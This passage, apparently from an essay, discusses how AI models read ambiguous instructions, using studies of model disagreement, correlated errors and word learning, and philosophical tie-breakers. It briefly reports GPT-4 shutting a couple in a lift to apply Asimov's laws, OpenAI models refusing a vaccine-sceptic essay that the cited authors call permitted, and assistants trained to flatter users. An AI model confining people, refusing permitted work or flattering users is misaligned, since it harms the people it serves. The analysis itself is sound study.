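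In one ambiguous case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3, acting as a judge, passed the response because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. Accuracy can mean saying nothing false or giving a true overall picture, and both are sensible standards. A definition of accuracy would settle which standard applies, but ranking accuracy above or below other principles wouldn't.

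Some rules are both ambiguous and in conflict with themselves. Luxi He and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or, by inaction, to let them come to harm. When told of a deadly virus and a strict lockdown, the model shut a couple in the lift to stop them going out. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good. "Harm" can mean only physical injury, or it can include confinement as well. If it includes confinement, the law's two halves conflict, because the robot must neither confine the couple nor let them go out and risk infection.

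Models can also disagree because one of them has made a mistake. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) studied models that judge whether a helper in a Korean support conversation has followed a set of criteria. Each criterion was written in several ways, including pairs of sentences that meant the same thing. Six small or inexpensive current models changed their verdict between two equivalent sentences in 11 to 15 per cent of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, correctly noted that a counsellor had summarised the conversation, but misread a double negative and ruled that this broke a requirement not to finish without summarising. When the verdicts on two equivalent sentences differ, at least one must be wrong, so the difference can't be justified by saying that two readings were equally natural.

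In another part of the study, both readings were sensible. In thirty-six cases, the criterion had an exception and the client only hinted that it applied. Suppose the helper must ask about the client's situation before giving advice, unless the client has asked for advice, and the client says, "I wish somebody would tell me what to do." On a literal reading, the client hasn't asked. The share of verdicts that matched the literal reading ranged from 43 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with criteria in Korean to 92 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano with criteria in English. The range within each language was nearly as wide.

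GPT-5.4 nano was also the least consistent of the six when given the same case again, so it may have missed some of the hints. But missed hints don't explain all the variation between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the most consistent, took the literal reading in 78 per cent of cases with Korean criteria and 65 per cent with English ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was almost as consistent, but took the literal reading in about 50 per cent of cases in both languages. Han and Kim collected no human verdicts, so their results can't show which model reads hints as a Korean client would want.

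### Does agreement show that a reading is correct?

One could try to settle a tie by asking several models and following the majority. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so if they all read an instruction the same way, that is some evidence of how people use the words. In the experiments on text and purpose, models' average ratings were close to people's.

However, models share much of their training, so five that agree are not like five independent witnesses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied claims that are simply true or false. Suppose that one model wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false claims and another a share p₂, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is then

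p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10 and 5 per cent and their errors are uncorrelated, they both accept the same 0.5 per cent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, that rises to about 2.5 per cent, five times as many, even though each model is as accurate as before.

In tests of 15 open models, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families helped little. When Gorbett and colleagues inferred each model's verdict from its internal activity, errors were less correlated in cross-family pairs (0.26) than in same-family pairs (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of inferring the verdicts, that share rose slightly. They also cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading models carries about as much independent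 information as two votes.

Better models may not solve this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models are wrong, the more accurate ones agree with each other more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in forecasts on 568 questions. Its suggested explanations include overlapping training text and similar training on human feedback.

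Models could share a bias in how they read instructions for years without anyone noticing, because there may be no later event that shows which reading was right, as there is with a forecast. Suppose somebody asks five models whether a law on "fish oil" covers whale oil. They might all say no, because their training text nearly always classes whales as mammals. But the question was what the words meant in that law, and the New York jury of 1818 decided that they covered whale oil.

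Zhang and colleagues report that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. They think this breaks the specification, which requires models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. One can defend the refusal by citing the specification's accuracy requirement. But that defence has to rest on the specification, not on the models' agreement, since they would have agreed just as completely if they had all learnt the same misreading.

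### Is a model's bias a preference for natural properties?

If training gave models a preference for natural properties, their choices would be evidence of which reading is more natural. The best reason to think they have this preference is that models often prefer simple rules, and Lewis measured naturalness by the simplicity of definitions. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, gave GPT-4 strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label that matched both the first digit and the most common digit in three other positions. On new strings where these two digits differed, GPT-4 chose the first digit as the label.

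The researchers explain this preference with small models that they trained to continue sequences of symbols. In a simple sequence, each symbol depends only on the one before it, and in a complex one it depends on the last three. A complex rule can reproduce any simple sequence, so a simple sequence always fits both. For a long sequence of T symbols, an ideal statistical learner scores each kind of rule by roughly

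fit − ½ × (number of adjustable quantities) × log T.

This has the same form as the earlier toy score, with ½ log T in place of λ. With three possible symbols, the simple kind of rule has 6 adjustable quantities and the complex kind has 54. After 300 symbols, the penalties are about 17 and 154, so the simple kind scores much better when both fit. When two rules have the same number of adjustable quantities, the penalties cancel, just as λ cancelled for satisfaction and welfare.

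But the small models preferred simple rules only if they had been trained on both simple and complex sequences. Those trained only on complex sequences applied complex rules to simple ones too. On Lewis's view, a property's naturalness doesn't depend on anyone's training.

How simple a reading is for a model also depends on the features the model already has. It learned those features because they helped it predict text and get rewards, and they need not be perfectly natural. If training had somehow given a model "sert" as a basic feature, the 2030 reading would be simple for that model but still gerrymandered. Models also don't always choose the simpler reading. GPT-3 relied on whether an opinion was favourable rather than on the presence of an exclamation mark, which is surely a simpler feature.

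There is reason to expect the readings that models choose to overlap somewhat with the natural ones, because natural properties support generalisations and a model that has to predict a great deal of text should tend to pick them up. RoBERTa's gradual shift from word order to grammar fits this. The overlap would also explain why nobody needs to tell an assistant that its instructions will mean the same after 2030.

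Even a model that always favoured the more natural reading would have no preference between two equally natural ones, so something else in its training would have to determine whether it praises the bad business plan or warns the user. Training on people's ratings of single answers probably makes an assistant favour satisfying the user, whichever reading the company intended.

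## What else can choose between two natural readings?

Suppose that on the day the company's founder drafted the instruction "serve the user well", she emailed a colleague that she didn't want customers who felt good about losing money. In that case, she had welfare in mind, and the assistant should aim for welfare even if satisfaction is an equally natural reading. Her intention is a tie-breaker, which is anything other than naturalness that selects one of two tied readings, and the email is evidence of it. Williams mentions intention as an alternative to reference magnetism. On this alternative, when usage fits two candidates equally well, a shared intention to use the word for one of them could break the tie.

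### What the author had in mind

Intention can't decide between two readings if nobody intended either, as with the hospital's 1950 rule about telling the mother. Members of a group may also have different intentions. Suppose five managers approved the company's instruction, three thinking of satisfaction and two of welfare. We could go by the majority, but the managers may have chosen the word "well" because they couldn't agree on anything more definite.

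When authors never considered a question, we can ask what they would have said about it. The parent who pointed at a dalmatian and banned "that kind of animal" from the sofa would probably have said that poodles had to stay off too. But the answer can depend on when we ask. The founder might have said "welfare" just after hearing about a user who lost his savings, and "satisfaction" just after losing a thousand subscribers to a friendlier competitor, so there is probably no single answer she would have given.

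The founder may also have intended both. Many managers want their customers to be pleased because they assume pleased customers are better off. If she does too, satisfaction is her immediate aim and welfare her ultimate one, and she may never have considered which to give up if they conflict.

Intention can't replace naturalness either, because Kripke's sceptic can doubt what people intend as easily as what their words mean. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Glenn says "Let's write a fugue!" and the sceptic suggests that this expresses a plan to write a fugue if it is before a certain date and a novel if it is later. Nothing Glenn has done so far rules this out. So naturalness, or something like it, has to rule out contrived plans like this one before the author's intention can be used to choose between the sensible ones.

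### Context and shared knowledge

Very young children use context to choose between equally natural candidates. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes several experiments that show this. In one, an adult peers into a bucket and says "Look, a fep!" while the child is busy with a different object. By 18 months, children follow the adult's gaze and take "fep" to mean the thing in the bucket. In another, an adult says "Let's glip the doll", does one thing to it, says "Oops!", then does something else and says "There!" Children conclude that glipping is the second action. Psychologists disagree about whether the children work out what the adult intends or simply attend to whatever the adult attends to.

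A contrast can also supply the missing information. In a 1978 experiment by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett, an adult asked children for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". There were two trays, one blue and one olive green, and many of the children understood that "chromium" meant the olive colour. The company could do the same by writing "serve users well, don't just please them". This makes the satisfaction reading hard to defend, although it doesn't define welfare.

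Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009) built a model that learns words from context. Given a series of utterances and the objects present at each one, it infers the vocabulary that best explains what the speakers said. If speakers say "dax" once when a ball and a cup are on the table and once when a ball and a shoe are, the simplest explanation is that "dax" means "ball". But the model assumes that speakers think of each object under its everyday category, and does not address which aspect of the object they are naming.

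That omission matters for the company's assistant. The assistant knows which exchanges the company praised, just as the child knows which tray is on the table, but it doesn't know whether the company praised them for pleasing the user or for improving the user's life. Facts about the business may help. If doctors prescribe the assistant to people with insomnia, the company probably means welfare, and if the assistant tells jokes to people waiting for trains, satisfaction seems more likely. A general-purpose assistant does both kinds of work, sometimes for the same person, so facts about the business may not settle which one the company meant.

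Context also has to be shared. When a manager with one folder open says "delete all the old drafts", a colleague at the same screen knows which drafts to delete, but an assistant that receives only the sentence doesn't. The manager may not realise that the assistant can't see the folder.

### Three dalmatians

Examples are especially good at showing how general an instruction is. Suppose the parent points at three dogs in a row, all dalmatians. The examples fit both "dalmatian" and "dog", but most people would begin to suspect that the parent objects only to dalmatians.

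Xu and Tenenbaum explain this with the size principle. If a word applies to K things and somebody picks an example at random, the chance of getting any particular one is 1/K. For n examples, the probability is

p(examples | reading) = (1/K)ⁿ,

provided that the reading covers all of them. If it fails to cover even one, the probability is zero.

Suppose a town has 1,000 dogs and 100 of them are dalmatians. If "dalmatian" is the right reading, the chance of getting these three examples is (1/100)³, or one in a million. If "dog" is the right reading, it is (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion. The three examples therefore favour "dalmatian" by 1,000 to 1. Seeing only dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence if the parent had meant dogs in general.

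We also have to multiply by how likely each reading was beforehand. People usually talk about dogs rather than breeds, so suppose "dog" starts out 20 times as likely as "dalmatian". One dalmatian favours "dalmatian" by 10 to 1, which leaves "dog" ahead by 2 to 1. After three dalmatians, "dalmatian" is ahead by 50 to 1. If the second example had been a poodle, the dalmatian reading would have been impossible.

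The size principle depends on these prior expectations. The narrowest reading of any set of examples is that the word covers only those examples. If we thought every possible set of dogs equally likely to be the word's meaning, this reading would always be the most probable, and we'd never apply the word to a new dog. Xu and Tenenbaum conclude that learners must give almost no credence to most possible meanings, such as "dogs if first observed before next Monday and cats after that". So examples, like intentions, are useful only once something has excluded the gerrymandered readings.

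Researchers later disputed whether people really reason this way. Another group had found that the effect disappeared, or even reversed, when people saw the examples one after another instead of all together. In *Still Suspicious*, the psychologists Lewis and Frank (2018) ran 12 experiments with 50 people each to find out why. They asked people to help Mr Frog, who speaks another language. People saw one or three "wugs", such as green peppers, and then picked out all the other wugs from 24 pictures. The experiments tested whether they would include peppers of other kinds.

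In the six experiments where people saw single examples first, three examples made them choose more narrowly than one did, by 1.1 to 1.43 standard deviations. Showing the pictures together rather than in sequence made no reliable difference. In the six experiments where the sets of three came first, the effect was absent or slightly reversed. Lewis and Frank think that people who had already seen three green peppers still had them in mind when they saw a single one. An example's effect on how somebody reads an instruction may therefore depend on what else they have just seen.

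It also matters who chose the examples. If the parent's friends own only dalmatians, three dalmatians in a row are to be expected, and we can't infer from them whether the parent meant dogs or only dalmatians. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated an experiment in which people learned a word from an example. People extended the word less widely if a knowledgeable teacher had picked the example than if an uninformed person had, although the difference was smaller than in the original study. A company that carefully picks twenty exchanges to illustrate good service therefore gives its assistant more information than one that praises the first twenty it comes across.

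### Why more examples may not help

Satisfaction and welfare can both fit every example and be equally broad. Suppose there are 10,000 possible exchanges, of which 6,000 would please the user, 6,000 would benefit the user and 5,000 would do both. The company praises twenty, all from the 5,000. Each reading gives every example a probability of 1/6,000, so the examples favour satisfaction over welfare by

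(6,000/6,000)²⁰ = 1 to 1.

A thousand examples of this kind would leave the odds at 1 to 1. The odds would change if one reading covered more exchanges than the other. If 8,000 exchanges would please users and only 6,000 would benefit them, twenty random examples would favour the welfare reading by about 315 to 1. But nobody knows how to count all the possible exchanges, and the company probably didn't choose its examples at random.

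However, the examples contain a suspicious coincidence. If the company meant satisfaction, about one in six randomly chosen examples should have pleased the user without benefiting them. If it meant welfare, about one in six should have benefited the user without pleasing them. None of the twenty examples did either. The size principle therefore favours a third reading, on which the assistant serves a user well only if it does both. This reading covers 5,000 exchanges, and the twenty examples favour it over either of the others by (6/5)²⁰, or about 38 to 1. It is hardly gerrymandered, and the company may well have had it in mind.

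On this third reading, the assistant should look for a tactful way to warn the user whose business plan is bad. But if any warning will make the user unhappy, the assistant can't serve them well, and the reading doesn't determine whether the assistant should please them or benefit them.

The company needs an example in which the two readings call for different responses. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that people learn words for materials more easily from differently shaped objects. A wooden chair could illustrate "wood" or "chair", but a wooden chair, bowl and shelf together can only illustrate "wood". Similarly, one exchange that the company praised, in which the assistant warned an annoyed user, does more to distinguish the readings than a thousand correct train times. A few such examples can strongly affect models too, as the experiment with the trading ships showed.

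### Charity

Philosophers use "charity" to mean preferring the interpretation that makes a person most reasonable. Williams, in *Normative Reference Magnets*, uses this idea to explain what gives people's thoughts their content. On this account, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that best explains their actions given their experience. It must also show the person responding, as far as possible, to good reasons. Consistent beliefs and desires aren't enough, because someone could consistently want nothing but a saucer of mud, or not care what happens to them on future Tuesdays.

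Williams can use charity to exclude grue. Suppose somebody has found 500 emeralds, all green. They could consistently conclude that all emeralds are green or that all emeralds are grue. But if 500 green emeralds are a good reason to believe the first and no reason to believe the second, then, other things equal, we should interpret the person as believing the first. The 2030 reading fails for a similar reason. Caring about users' satisfaction until 2030 and about the number of messages afterwards is much like being indifferent to future Tuesdays.

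Charity can help us choose between two sensible readings when naturalness can't. The town that asked for the timetable that saves passengers the most time could have meant the total or the average. A timetable that saved one passenger an hour and helped nobody else might have the best average, but hardly any town would have a reason to want it. This is a reason to prefer the total, even though neither measure is more natural.

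Charity is less decisive for "serve the user well". The company has good reasons to benefit its users and also to please them, since they are adults who pay for the service. A moralist might say that a reasonable company would put users' welfare first, while an investor might say it would put pleasing them first. Charity requires us to know what is reasonable, and people who interpret an instruction differently often disagree about that.

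Readers also risk attributing their own opinions to the author. An assistant convinced that flattery is always bad for people will conclude that any reasonable company must have meant welfare, and then nobody could ever instruct it to cheer someone up. Clear evidence of what the author wants should override charity, just as it overrides naturalness. A company that writes "keep them happy, whatever it costs them" may be unreasonable, but it has not told its assistant to promote welfare.

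### Precedents and canons

People who apply a rule repeatedly can settle a tie by following their first decision. If the company's first reviewer approves a warning about a bad investment, later reviewers can treat this as a precedent. The welfare reading then starts to fit the company's usage better, and after enough such decisions the tie is gone. George Wilson, whose view of meaning the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks something like this normally happens. On his view, no existing property fixes in advance how we must use a word, and we settle what we mean by it only over time. Critics object that this may turn meaning into whatever we happen to decide, and that Kripke's sceptic can attack Wilson's account too.

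We can accept Wilson's view for a phrase that started out with two equally good readings without accepting it for all meaning. The first decision is worth following even if it was no better than the alternative, because users and reviewers benefit from knowing what to expect. But a careless first decision can bind everyone who comes later.

People also have to interpret precedents, which can be as unclear as the parent's dalmatian. The warning about an investment could be a precedent for warnings about money, or for telling users any unwelcome truth. After the US Supreme Court ruled that Smith had used a gun by trading it for cocaine, courts still didn't know whether someone who *receives* a gun for drugs has used it, until the Supreme Court decided in 2007 that they have not.

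Judges also rely on canons, general principles for interpreting legal texts. Under one canon, a general word at the end of a list covers only things like those before it, so a ban on "cars, motorbikes and other vehicles" probably doesn't apply to prams. Some canons, like this one, are rough generalisations about how people write. Others are about who should suffer from an unclear text. Under the rule of lenity, which Scalia invoked in Smith's case, judges resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The usual justification is that people should have fair warning of what can send them to prison. Someone can accept the rule without believing that Congress meant the narrower reading.

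Canons often conflict. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued in 1950 that almost every canon has an opposite that lawyers can cite just as easily. Judges also disagree about when a canon applies. The majority in Smith's case, for example, thought the law was clear enough to convict him. Even an undisputed canon may not settle the choice between satisfaction and welfare. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which here is the company. That suggests favouring the user, but leaves open whether to favour what the user wants now or what would be good for them. AI developers can give their models a canon to follow, but as the study of 56 rules showed, this can make models agree on a reading without establishing that it is right.

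### Is there a special moral property?

If two communities apply a colour word to slightly different shades, we readily say that they mean different colours. Moral words seem different. Williams imagines two countries in a version of a thought experiment that Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published in 1992. The people of Utilitas blame anyone who doesn't choose the option with the most pleasure, while the people of Kantopia blame anyone who acts in a way they couldn't will as a general law. Suppose a Kantopian says it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save many, and someone from Utilitas says it isn't. Many philosophers think these two really disagree, so both must be talking about wrongness even though they use the word so differently.

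Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson have proposed that reference magnetism explains this. In their view, some moral property is elite, meaning natural enough to be especially easy to refer to, and the moral words of both countries refer to it. The proposal requires more than the weak version of magnetism. The elite property can't fit both countries' usage perfectly, so naturalness has to outweigh some of the difference in fit.

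It is less clear that an elite property would settle what it is to serve a user well, because "well" isn't obviously a moral word here. A waiter can serve a table well without doing anything of moral importance. If "well" is a moral word, the elite property might be rightness, which is different from both satisfaction and welfare. Helping a user cheat an elderly relative could please and benefit the user but still be wrong.

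Perhaps there is also an elite property of being good for a person. That could help with the dying man who asks about his novel, because it could make one theory of welfare correct even if people use the word "welfare" in ways that fit several. But it would help only after we had decided that the company meant welfare. An elite property may settle what "good" or "welfare" refers to, but a company that can refer to welfare can still tell its assistant to satisfy people.

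David Mokriski has pointed out that Dunaway and McPherson's approach has consequences for how we do ethics. If moral words refer to a highly natural property, and natural properties have simple definitions, then a moral theory's simplicity is evidence that it is true. This favors theories with a single basic principle, such as utilitarianism and contractualism, over pluralism, which has several, and particularism, which doubts that morality consists of principles at all. The same reasoning would favor hedonism about welfare over a long list of goods, provided that pleasure is a single thing.

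Some people will welcome this, since scientists also prefer simple theories. Others will find it suspicious that a theory about words can count against the view that both honesty and kindness matter in themselves. Vayrynen argues that certain views about how moral words refer commit us to moral claims. For example, the view that "right" means "maximises happiness" implies utilitarianism. Such direct implications often make the view about words less credible, even to people who like the moral theory.

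Williams explains the agreement between the two countries without giving simple moral theories an advantage. In both countries, judging an act to be wrong leads people to blame whoever did it. Charity favours interpreting them as blaming people for what there is good reason to blame, so both words refer to what is actually wrong. Williams assumes, as an example, that wrong acts are those that break Kant's categorical imperative, but readers can substitute their own moral theory. The explanation therefore requires a moral theory and can't be used to determine which one is correct. Nor could the assistant use it to determine what is good for the dying man.

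### Does every clarification need another?

Stated intentions, canons and written precedents are more text to interpret. If the company adds that "well" means "in the user's long-term interest", someone can ask whether "long-term" means a year or a lifetime, and whether the user or experts decide what is in the user's interest. A sentence that answers these questions will contain words that also have several readings.

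Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that any rule we could give a machine can be misinterpreted because, as they take from Wittgenstein, no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. Suppose we tell a machine to make as many people happy as possible. If we explain happiness by mentioning smiling, the machine might paralyse everyone's face into a grin. Such misreadings are more dangerous when the machine has more power over the world, whereas a program that can only play chess does no harm by finding an unexpected way to win.

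Badea and Artus compare this with the "flying wedge" in American football. Players linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. The rules allowed it, but it was dangerous and made the game boring, so the sport banned it. People wanted football to reward skill and flair, although neither word appeared in the rules. A rule telling players to interpret all the others artistically wouldn't have helped, because players would have had to interpret that one too. Badea and Artus conclude that values outside the rules must guide how a machine applies the rules, and that we should teach these values partly by demonstrating them instead of stating them.

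No text excludes every misreading, but a tie-breaker only has to settle the case at hand. "Long-term interest" could mean interest over a year or over a lifetime, as judged by the user or by a financial adviser. On any of these readings, the assistant should probably warn a user who is about to lose their savings. The ban on the flying wedge likewise dealt with that tactic, even if players went on to invent others. Each clarification may itself need clarifying, but that would make clarification useless only if it had to settle every possible case before it could settle any.

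We can ignore most of the remaining readings because they are gerrymandered. But the company should expect new cases to reveal new ambiguities, especially if its assistant talks to thousands of people a day.

### Asking, and acting without an answer

The simplest tie-breaker is to ask the author. Asking can work even if the author never had a relevant intention, because the question may lead them to form one. Their reply is then a new decision, like the chemists' decision about "lead", but the assistant can follow it just as well. The assistant needs to ask the right person. The user can say whether they would like praise, but only the company can say whether serving users well means giving them what they would like.

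Asking takes time, though, and sometimes one option is acceptable on both readings. Suppose the assistant can praise the business plan (A), praise its good points and offer to go through the risks (B), or bluntly list everything wrong with it (C). The scores in the table are invented, and c is the penalty for asking.

| Act | If the company meant satisfaction | If it meant welfare | Average at even odds |
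|---|---|---|---|
| A: praise the plan | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| B: praise and offer to discuss the risks | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C: list the faults | −20 | 10 | −5 |
| Ask, then do A or C | 10 − c | 10 − c | 10 − c |

B is never the best of the first three options once we know what the company meant, but when the two readings are equally likely, it is much better than A or C. Asking is better still if its cost, c, is less than 4, because 10 − c is then more than 6.

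The assistant may have some evidence about which reading is right. If p is the probability that the company meant satisfaction, the average score of A is

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20.

A's average score is above 6 only if p is above about 0.87, so the assistant should be quite confident before it simply praises the plan. If p is 0.95, A scores 8.5 on average, and asking is worthwhile only if it lowers the score by less than 1.5.

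This calculation assumes that the author has an answer to give. Suppose the company can answer with probability q, and the assistant falls back on B if it can't. Asking then scores 10q + 6(1 − q) − c, or 6 + 4q − c, which is better than B's score of 6 only if c is less than 4q. If there is an even chance of getting an answer, c has to be less than 2. But the company's answer will often apply to many conversations. If c is 400 for a meeting, that comes to only 0.4 per conversation if the assistant can use the result a thousand times.

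Another assumption is that an option like B exists. If the user wants only praise, even a gentle offer to discuss the risks might score −10 on the satisfaction reading. B would then average −2 at even odds, which is still better than A or C, but it would no longer be acceptable on both readings. The scores also have to be comparable. We need to know that the company considers a loss of 20 in satisfaction as bad as a loss of 20 in welfare, and it may never have compared them.

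The hardest assumption to justify is that even odds make sense here. If the founder meant one thing and we don't know which, we can give each possibility a probability, but if there is no fact about what she meant, it is unclear what the probabilities would be probabilities of. Williams (2013), in *Decision making under indeterminacy*, discusses this problem using a story about a selfish man, Alpha, who is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet. Somebody called Omega will come out, and it will be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha can spend perhaps 100 dollars now to make Omega thousands of dollars richer.

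If the machine instead gave Alpha an ordinary 50 per cent chance of survival, he could work out whether to invest. In Williams's example, investing scores 100 if he survives and −100 if he doesn't, an average of 0. Not investing scores 10 and −90, an average of −40, so he should invest. The scores are the same with the Cabinet, but there is "no recipe" for combining them.

Williams argues that rational people in Alpha's position would sometimes invest and sometimes not. In the published version, *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), he argues more generally that we have to choose arbitrarily how to resolve the indeterminacy, and that our choice then constrains what we may do later. This is like following a precedent that was first set by a coin toss. The account also seems to exclude B, since B isn't the best act on either reading of what the company meant. Williams describes the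 account as opposed to compromise.

This advice is less attractive for an assistant than for Alpha, because Alpha is gambling with his own money, while the assistant acts for a company and advises a user who could lose theirs. If the assistant arbitrarily picks the satisfaction reading and praises the plan, anyone who reads the instruction as being about welfare can reasonably complain. If it does B, it can justify its choice to people who favour either reading, without assigning probabilities to the readings. Philosophers have not agreed on a general solution. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) compares three kinds of view about how to guide people when it is indeterminate what they morally ought to do.

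An assistant that has to act before anyone replies can at least tell the company which reading it followed. Even if the company had no opinion when it wrote the instruction, it can then correct the reading before the next user arrives with a business plan.
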